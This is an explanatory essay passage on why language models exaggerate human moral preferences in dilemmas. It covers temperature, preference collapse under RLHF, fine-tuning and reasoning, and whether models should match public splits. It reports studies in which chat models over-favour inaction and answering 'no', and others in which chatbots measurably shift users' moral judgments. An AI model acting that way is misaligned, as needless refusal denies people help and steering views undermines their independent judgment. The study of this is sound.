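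A study of school tests found nearly this result with real data. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 open models about a thousand multiple-choice questions with known distributions of student answers. Most models, especially the largest, put almost all their probability on one answer. The researchers then raised each model's temperature to the value that best matched the students, which made the models' answers more human-like. Yet only a few very large models, on one group of reading questions, clearly beat a baseline that gave the correct answer the same probability on every question. On that group, the correlation between a model's confidence and the share of students who answered correctly ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, and it was mostly weaker on the other questions. On some fourth-grade history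 questions, certain models were more confident where more students failed. Test questions have right answers and moral dilemmas may not, but in both cases it is easier to make a model less confident on every question than to make it less confident on the particular questions that divide people.

Dropout adds only variation between runs of one model, which also has a different source from variation between people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret certain words, describes variation between runs as noise around a single fixed judgment and variation between people as real differences in interpretation.

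A more direct test would check whether a model is uncertain on the same questions that divide people. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with several measures of model uncertainty in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*. Some measures tracked the uncertainty of human groups, though for certain measures the match got worse as models grew. The Moral Machine's published AMCEs do not allow such a test because they average over millions of different crashes.

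Kwon and colleagues would prefer models to learn moral uncertainty from their training data instead of having it "injected ad hoc" when they answer. They also note that extra randomness is a problem when stakes are high, because the same dilemma could be decided differently from one run to the next. Falk and Lapesa (2025) tested the training approach in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*. They trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to label the moral values in texts, and its confidence matched human disagreement better when the training target reflected how annotators had divided. The kidney study fine-tuned its models on single choices by single people, so no training example showed how a group had divided.

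## What could cause the exaggeration

Dropout can weaken a model's preferences without showing why they were so strong. Developers build a chatbot in steps, and the exaggeration could enter at any of them. They first train a base model to predict text. They then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, followed by training on human preferences or other rewards. Whoever runs the finished model chooses the temperature and sometimes whether the model reasons before it answers.

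### Temperature

A model divides its scores by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities. With two possible answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. Odds of 4 to 1 at temperature 1 therefore become 4^(1/0.6), or about 10 to 1, at temperature 0.6. This changes the split between the answers from 80 to 20 to about 91 to 9, and a temperature of 0.47 would make it 95 to 5.

Low temperature settings probably account for some of the uniformity in published results. Jin and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where a model that favors one option 51 to 49 chooses it every time, just as a model that is certain would. But the kidney study used temperature 1, and for four fifths of its combinations of model and question, the model still chose the same patient in all 60 runs. Sauter and Schirmer also sampled at temperature 1. For most developers in their study, newer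 models tended to give the rule-breaking action a probability below 25 percent. The 2023 study that supplied the dilemmas had found models much less certain.

The two-option format doesn't seem to fully explain the exaggeration either. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o exaggerated people's judgments of competence from faces both when it had to choose between two options and when it used nine-point rating scales.

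### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to earn a high reward while staying close to the model it started from. This can turn a divided opinion into a nearly unanimous one even if every step works as intended.

Suppose that 80 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The usual reward model has the Bradley-Terry form that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients, with rewards r as exponents:

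P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

An 80 to 20 split therefore gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Now let p be the probability that the trained model answers A, and p₀ the probability before training. Training maximises

p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The first two terms are the expected reward. The bracket is the KL divergence from the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

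ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (r_A − r_B)/β,

which means that the final odds are the starting odds times 4^(1/β). With even starting odds and β = 0.25, they are 4⁴, or 256 to 1.

| Penalty weight β | Final odds from an even start | Final odds from a 4 to 1 start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 16 to 1 (94%) |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 (94%) | 64 to 1 (98%) |
| 0.25 | 256 to 1 (99.6%) | 1,024 to 1 (99.9%) |
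| 0.1 | about 1 million to 1 | about 4 million to 1 |

Only one cell in the table, an even start with β = 1, preserves the human split. A base model that already matched people would exaggerate the split even at β = 1, because training multiplies its odds by the human odds a second time. If the base model starts out even, a penalty weight of β changes the human split exactly as sampling at temperature β would. In theory, running the model at temperature 4 would undo a β of 0.25, but some of the kidney models produced mostly gibberish even at temperature 2.

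Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the model virtually disregards minority preferences. With no penalty, a 51 to 49 split among raters is enough to make the model always give the majority's answer. The bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better ratings would not remove it. Stopping training early helps, but the training objective is still biased.

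Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, equal to their entropy in natural logarithms. The optimal odds of A over B are then exp(r_A − r_B), or 4 to 1, the same as among the raters. They tried a version of this on two models and measured the KL divergence between each trained model and its reward model. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. More than half of the mismatch remained, and the test compared the models with reward models rather than with people's answers to dilemmas.

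*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes a related result from training without a reward model, on human-written responses, with more weight on those that people preferred. In all four combinations of model and dataset, this weighting improved the fit to preferences but made human responses less probable than equal weighting did. Randomly reassigning the same weights also made human responses less probable, so some of the drop comes from uneven weighting itself.

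A rough check against the Moral Machine results treats each human share as the split on a single question and assumes an even start and β = 0.25. The formula then predicts that a model spares women 72 percent of the time, pedestrians 69 percent and humans over pets 99.5 percent. GPT-4's figures are 70, 75 and above 95. On law the formula predicts 95 percent, and GPT-4's figure is 80. The formula fails badly on fitness, where it predicts 78 percent for the fit and GPT-4 spares them 45 percent of the time, and on age, where it predicts 99 percent for the young and GPT-4o spares them 60 percent of the time. The value of β is arbitrary, and a different one would improve some predictions and worsen others. No value would match GPT-4's result on fitness, because from an even start the formula cannot turn a majority into a minority.

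The larger problem is that raters mostly compare replies to ordinary requests, and dilemmas about failed brakes or a single kidney may be rare. If so, the reward model never learns the 80 to 20 split that the derivation starts from. Preference training could still make models more decisive generally, for instance if raters prefer clear answers to hedged ones. That would also help explain why models often answer just as uniformly when they side with the minority.

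Rewards can also have this effect without human raters. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines post-training in which a model rewards its own moral arguments, and concludes that it makes models "decisive but pliable". In theory, preference collapse is therefore enough to cause exaggeration, but exaggeration can also arise without it, and nobody has shown that preference collapse produced the results on dilemmas.

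### Fine-tuning a model for chat

The most direct evidence that post-training changes moral choices comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025). They studied omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. People have this bias, so models exaggerate it when theirs is stronger.

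In the first of four studies, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. On the dilemmas, which included assisted suicide and whistleblowing, the models endorsed inaction more than people did.

The effect was most extreme in questions about helping others, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant changing nothing. On these questions, then, the models added a bias towards inaction rather than exaggerating a human one.

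A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. A third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmItheAsshole. Most models leaned towards "no" whatever it meant. On the everyday conflicts, changing the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on human responses from psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat model had strong omission and yes-no biases and the other two did not. The base model could have shown no bias because it answered almost at random, and random answers favour neither side. Centaur's lack of bias makes that explanation less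 convincing, because Centaur was fine-tuned too. The data used for fine-tuning seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself.

This evidence comes from one model family, though, and an omission bias explains little of the Moral Machine results. The bias could strengthen the preference for staying on course, which people hold by only 53 to 47, but not the preference for humans over pets.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to reduced spread. It compared base and chatbot versions of three models on many tasks where people differ. In one task, the model saw some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. The table converts the published losses into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each version gave to the person's actual answer.

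| Model | Correct, base | Correct, chatbot | Typical probability, base | Typical probability, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

The chatbot versions of Gemma and Qwen picked the right answer almost as often as the base models, but they put far too much probability on their picks and left very little for the other answers people gave. Llama changed much less, so the damage depends on the developer's training method. To fix this, Sorensen and colleagues train the base model on answers from many people, without any reward. The model then does best by matching the distribution of those answers. On the same survey, this raised the typical probability to between 23 and 26 percent, slightly above that of the base models.

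### Which stage of post-training matters

A chatbot goes through several stages of training, so comparing it with its base model does not show which stage narrowed its answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied each stage separately using copies of the open model Olmo 3 that its developers released after each stage. They had each copy answer every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks from arithmetic to contested topics, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

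In the line of models that reason before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity, and preference training removed only another 4 percent. The fine-tuning examples came from two other models. In the line that answers directly, which learned from a broader mix of examples, supervised fine-tuning removed 38 percent and preference training 23 percent. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of its diversity, though their rewards came mostly from mathematics, code and following instructions, which don't involve moral opinions.

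If moral choices follow the same pattern, imitation could matter more than preference collapse. A student model that learns from a teacher with uniform opinions will tend to copy that uniformity, regardless of what people think. But variety in the text differs from disagreement in the verdicts. On contested topics, for example, the reasoning models' answers became much more alike, yet on balance they still contradicted one another.

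Karouzos and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, but the narrowing also appears at temperature 1. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each factual question from the base and chatbot versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten answers fell into one group of similar texts for 1 percent of questions with the base version and 28.5 percent with the chatbot version.

### The training text

Takemoto offered two explanations for the models' uncompromising choices when he first reported them, but he tested neither. One is that the choices reflect the training data, "where the models are often rewarded for making confident predictions". The other is that much of the text probably came from Western sources, so the models learned to overemphasise Western values.

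The first suggestion does not fit ordinary text prediction. If 80 percent of the relevant texts take side A and the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

Suppose 80% of the answers in the pretraining data favour one option, and a model gives that option probability q. The expected cross-entropy loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8, where it is 0.50. At q = 0.99 it rises to 0.93, so pretraining penalises the overconfidence it is supposed to reward. Rewards for confidence are more plausible in post-training.

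Text can still be more one-sided than people. Many writers argue that human lives matter more than animals' lives, but few people who would spare a dog over a criminal write about it. A base model that perfectly reproduced the split among writers would then exaggerate the public's preference. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, considers it almost certain that trolley problems and their textbook discussions are in the training data, so a model may also repeat the standard answer to these well-known dilemmas.

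The Moral Machine's country data give Takemoto's second suggestion mixed support. People in individualistic cultures have a stronger preference for saving the larger group. But he also uses Western sources to explain why models favour women so strongly, and among people that preference is strongest in the Southern cluster. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto later suggested that models may have absorbed the maxim "women and children first" and applied it too rigidly. That doesn't fit the GPT-4o models, which are close to people on gender and favour the young less than people do.

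The direction of many preferences probably comes from the training text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven base models with their chatbot versions and found that the base models already separated different kinds of moral language internally. Post-training selectively changed this structure, in ways that differed by model family. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) give a similar account of models' cognitive biases. Earlier work had found that instruction tuning can amplify these biases.

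Pretraining text alone can't easily explain why a model's preferences would reverse. One update changed Gemini 1.5 Flash's strong preference for passengers into an equally strong preference for pedestrians. Unless Google also replaced the base model, something after pretraining must have caused the change.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning could make answers more uniform even if no single argument is decisive. Suppose a model considers five independent arguments, each with an 80 percent chance of favouring A, and goes with the majority. It would choose A 94 percent of the time. Reasoning could also make answers less uniform by raising objections that a quick answer skips. The finding that reasoning brings small models closer to people on the nine AMCEs does not show which effect occurs, because that distance also falls when a model stops misreading the dilemmas.

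In April 2026 Madur had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each judge 100 scenarios three times without reasoning and three times with it. Reasoning changed the model's majority verdict on 1 percent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and on up to 9 percent for Qwen.

The study had no human answers for comparison, so it did not measure whether extended reasoning makes models more decisive than people. The paper also reports no result on spread, although the released files include a measure of it for each scenario. In every combination of model and mode, the three verdicts agreed on at least 93 of the 100 scenarios, so the models were already highly uniform without extended reasoning. But three of the five models ran at temperature zero, which would make their verdicts uniform anyway.

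Thinking also brought the models closer to one another on the 21 scenarios that had divided them. Of the ten pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed in instant mode and 6.7 in thinking mode. Madur calls this suggestive, since it would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The amount of reasoning also varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude, a sentence or two, to 2,639 for Qwen.

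Other evidence also suggests that reasoning plays a small role. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they turned it on. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped reasoning models from reasoning, accuracy fell on hard tasks but the answers did not regain their lost diversity, so whatever had narrowed them was already part of the model.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

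To tell these causes apart, researchers could put the same dilemmas to one model after each stage of its training, with and without reasoning, and compare its splits with those of people. Each cause would produce a different result in this test. The researchers would need to balance the labels, vary the wording, and use a temperature of 1 as well as lower temperatures.

| Cause | When the exaggeration would appear |
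|---|---|
| Low temperature | Only below temperature 1, at any stage |
| Training text | Already in the base model |
| Imitation of example answers | After supervised fine-tuning |
| Training on preferences | After preference training, and more with a smaller penalty |
| Reasoning | Only when the model reasons first |

No published study appears to have measured the exaggeration after each stage of training. Cheung and colleagues' comparison covers only the beginning and end of training, for one model. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on moral scenarios after each stage of post-training, but it measures how often the model takes an action it has judged wrong. This gap between judgment and action was present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training did not enlarge it. Reinforcement learning added a small increase "consistent with sharpening",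 meaning that answers that were already likely became more likely. The study also compared two chatbots built on the same Llama 3.1 base model. Meta's chatbot showed the gap, but Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, did not, so differences in post-training can change moral behaviour even when the base model is the same.

The main practical obstacle is that base models continue a text and often don't answer the question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested only post-trained versions of Olmo for this reason. Kwon and colleagues' method of reading the probabilities of the two labels could avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to write an answer, though the probabilities would mean little if a base model could not follow the dilemma. The 14 kidney pairs would be suitable questions, since they are short and each has a known human split.

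## Whether a model should match the strength of human preferences

An experiment like that could show developers where the exaggeration comes from, but not whether they should remove it. Most of the studies use the human split as the target with little explanation.

One reason for a model to match the strength of human preferences is that a model consulted by many people works like a policy. If 1,000 people each ask a different adviser about a question on which the public splits 80 to 20, about 200 will hear the minority view. If they all ask a model that gives the majority view 95% of the time, only about 50 will hear it.

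People can also mistake the model's answers for public opinion. Someone who asks twice, or compares answers with a colleague, gets the same verdict and may conclude that hardly anyone disagrees. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents could publish the same mistake.

The third reason is that uniform answers hide reasonable disagreement. Dickerson and colleagues argue that when a model keeps returning one option, that option looks authoritative, though it may be one of several defensible choices. Patients who lose out then have fewer grounds to contest the decision. The researchers also suspect that models that rarely defer will push users into firm decisions where people would otherwise hesitate.

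### Whether a model's advice changes moral judgments

How much a mismatch in strength matters depends on whether models influence people's moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and the other from utilitarianism, which holds that the best act is the one that does the most good overall.

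In the first of two preregistered experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that they judged all 20 again without a model. The discussions were short, about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

Ten of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that does more good than harm, and ten describe a similar act that does not. Let R₁ be the share of acts a person rejects in the first group and R₂ the share in the second. The standard formulas for the two inclinations are

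U = R₂ − R₁ and D = R₁ / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects five of the ten beneficial acts and nine of the others has a utilitarian score U of 0.4 and a deontological score D of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The published averages appear to be standardised, so a difference of 1 is about one standard deviation.

| Model | Inclination measured | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
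| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model shifted the inclination it argued for by more than 0.8 and had no significant effect on the other. After two weeks, about 70 percent of the deontological shift and 80 percent of the utilitarian shift remained. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts instead of adopting a principle.

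The second experiment partly addresses this. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that used no model, and ended with questions about 11 policies, such as compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. The deontological model again made people more deontological (0.45, against −0.18 in the control group). Lyu and colleagues estimate that this shift lowered agreement with ten of the 11 policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian model also changed people's inclinations, but that shift had no significant effect on their policy views. These estimates come from a mediation analysis, which assumes that nothing else connects people's moral inclinations with their policy views, and random assignment doesn't guarantee that.

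Three smaller studies point the same way:

- In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had instructions to change their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot shifted their judgments with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.74 to 1.58, which rose to between 1.04 and 2.07 after two weeks. The control chatbot changed nothing, although participants found both equally convincing.
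- *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic experiments on group pressure. Its 165 participants saw answers that went against accepted moral norms. A model that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did.
- *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of participants completely reversed their judgment of a trolley dilemma after reading a model's counterarguments. No comparison group received counterarguments from a person.

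In all of these studies, the models argued for a side on instruction or gave deliberately objectionable answers rather than their usual ones, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over to everyday use. The studies still show that people will take moral guidance from a model.

Even a weak influence could shift public opinion over time. Suppose that 80 percent of people favor one side and that each year one person in ten adopts the answer a model gives them. If the model gives the majority's answer 80 percent of the time, the split doesn't change. If it gives that answer 95 percent of the time, the majority grows to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 95, or 81.5 percent, after one year and to about 90 percent after ten. This calculation is crude because it leaves out everything else that changes people's minds.

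### One model against many people

One objection is that a model is a single respondent, and a single person may also answer consistently. A doctor who judged the same case differently each time would seem unreliable. Participants in the kidney studies mostly repeated their own choices, even on the pairs that divided people. On this view, comparing 60 answers from one model with the answers of 60 people confuses how consistent one respondent is with how much people differ.

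Dickerson and colleagues reply that they don't treat a model as a population. They ask whether a deployed model's answers are distributed like human judgments, which they call "the relevant comparison in settings where a single system is queried repeatedly". They add that sampling does not explain the mismatch, citing the models' small random variation and their failure to learn from one person's choices.

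This is a good reason to measure the gap, but it doesn't show that developers should close it. A judge also decides many cases, and few people would want the verdicts to vary in proportion to public opinion. The argument for closing the gap is stronger when one model replaces many people who would have decided differently. If one doctor turns a patient down, another may say yes, but asking the same model again is unlikely to help.

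### Choosing at random in proportion to opinion

Matching the human split would mean making some decisions at random. If a car must hit either one person or two in each of 1,000 crashes, always sparing the two results in 1,000 deaths. If the car spares the larger group in 75.5 percent of crashes, as people did in the Moral Machine, it hits the pair 245 times and 1,245 people die. The extra 245 deaths result from a random draw, not from any difference between those crashes and the others.

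Some of the people who spared the smaller group were probably responding to the signal or to the characters' ages, and others may have clicked on the wrong side. They were not asking for the choice to be made by lottery. A model that copied the overall split would spare the smaller group as often as people did, but without their reasons, and it would reproduce their mistakes. It would also agree with fewer people on average than a model that always took the majority's side, for the same reason that it would predict fewer of their choices.

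Choosing at random is reasonable when two people have equal claims, and respondents deciding who should get a kidney often chose to flip a coin when they had that option. But this supports a fair coin flip in close cases, not a weighted lottery in every case. Under a proportional lottery, a patient whom 20 percent of the public would choose has a 20 percent chance of being chosen, and it is hard to see why a patient's chance of survival should depend on popularity.

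### Preferences that a car should perhaps not copy

Kwon and colleagues used a dropout method to bring models closer to the human averages. They ask, but don't answer, whether designers should copy human behavior or aim for systems that go beyond human limitations and sometimes make better decisions.

For some preferences the answer seems fairly clear. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, even though people lean one way when forced to choose. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, an official committee of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives, took a similar position in the 20 rules of its *Report* (2017). Under Rule 9, "any distinction based on personal features", such as age or gender, is "strictly prohibited" in unavoidable accidents. Rule 7 requires cars to accept harm to animals if this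 prevents injury to people.

These rules imply definite AMCEs, which often differ from the human ones.

| Attribute | AMCE implied by the rules | Human AMCE | Examples from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 1 | 0.58 | GPT-4: above 0.9 |
| Age | 0 | 0.49 | GPT-4o: 0.2 |
| Social status | 0 | 0.35 | Claude 3 Opus: −0.3 |
| Fitness | 0 | 0.16 | Claude 3 Opus: −0.5 |
| Gender | 0 | 0.12 | GPT-4: 0.4; Claude 3 Opus: 0.7 |

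Under the German rules, a model should not exaggerate human preferences about gender. Exaggeration is an improvement on species, where GPT-4 comes closer to the required value than people do. GPT-4o's weak preference for the young also fits the rules better than the human preference does. Claude 3 Opus breaks the rule on fitness by favoring less fit people, even if it does so because it treats them as vulnerable.

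On the usual score, which measures distance from human preferences, a car that always spared people over pets and the larger group over the smaller, and ignored everything else, would do only slightly better than a coin flip. Its distance would be 0.98, compared with 1.07 for a coin flip and 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4.

The commission struggled with whether to save the larger group. Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The report argues that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest. It compares such programming to compulsory vaccination. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview about the rules, contrasts it with shooting down a hijacked plane, where the passengers are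 identifiable people.

In the example of the 1,000 crashes, this argument supports always sparing the pair. Someone who doesn't know which of the 3,000 people they will be has a 33 percent chance of dying under that rule and a 41.5 percent chance under the proportional lottery. The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not fully agree on cases where everyone involved is already in danger.

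The German legislature made only part of Rule 9 law. According to legal scholar Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the 2021 act on autonomous driving bans weighting human lives by personal characteristics but does not cover offsetting victims. Kirchmair thinks this omission makes the act a poor model for other countries, partly because surveys show strong public support for saving more people. Kirchmair believes that surveys alone should not settle the law, but that lawmakers shouldn't ignore a clear result from a well-designed one. Kirchmair also argues that the decision should be made by law rather than left to carmakers or car owners.

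### Simulating, advising and deciding

Much of this disagreement comes from applying one standard to different uses. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model can reflect a variety of views, and each suits a different purpose.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A model used to simulate survey respondents should meet this standard, so exaggeration is a fault there. The researcher still has to choose the population, since a model can't match both the Moral Machine's mostly young, male users and Bigman and Gray's participants.

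A model is steerably pluralistic if it answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate one kind of respondent, or a user who wants help thinking within a particular tradition. A model steered towards a group should still give varied answers, because the group's members disagree with each other.

Researchers who use a model to simulate people also have to ask it the right question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* asked six models three questions about the same scenarios: whether it is right to report a crime, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would. All six nearly always answered that reporting was right, but they predicted that people would report less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. The models' own decisions were closer to their moral judgments than to their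 predictions about people. Takemoto asked models which case is "better", so a uniform answer may be a moral judgment rather than a failed estimate of public opinion.

For advice, Sorensen and colleagues propose Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic reply includes every reasonable answer, meaning any answer supported by some inconclusive evidence or by a substantial part of the population.

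If a model matched the split in human preferences by telling 800 people to choose A and 200 to choose B, each person would get one confident verdict and no sign that others disagree. A reply that explained both sides could show the disagreement to all 1,000 people, even if they all got the same reply. The spread of repeated answers is therefore a poor test of an adviser, and a forced choice with a one-word answer prevents the model from explaining both sides.

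Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and presenting a fringe view beside a common one can create false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models are bad at this. Dickerson and colleagues similarly recommend showing several options with calibrated frequencies. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to give pluralistic replies, whereas an earlier system had to combine the outputs of several models. Users may not like these replies much, since participants in Russo and colleagues' study showed hardly any preference for merged replies.

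Consistency is desirable when a model makes the decision itself. Sorensen and colleagues say that the randomness in distributional pluralism is undesirable where a model's behavior "needs to be tightly controlled". A consistent model can still learn from the strength of human preferences, because strength also reflects how people trade one consideration against another. In the kidney data, for example, most people favored a young heavy drinker over an old rare drinker when the two were equally healthy, but not when only the younger one had a history of cancer. A rule that followed the majority on each pair would always give the same answer for that pair, but would switch to the older patient when the younger one had a history of cancer. In a system that allocates kidneys, the DeepSeek models' tendency to favor the younger patient regardless of health would be a more serious fault than the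 lack of variation in their answers.
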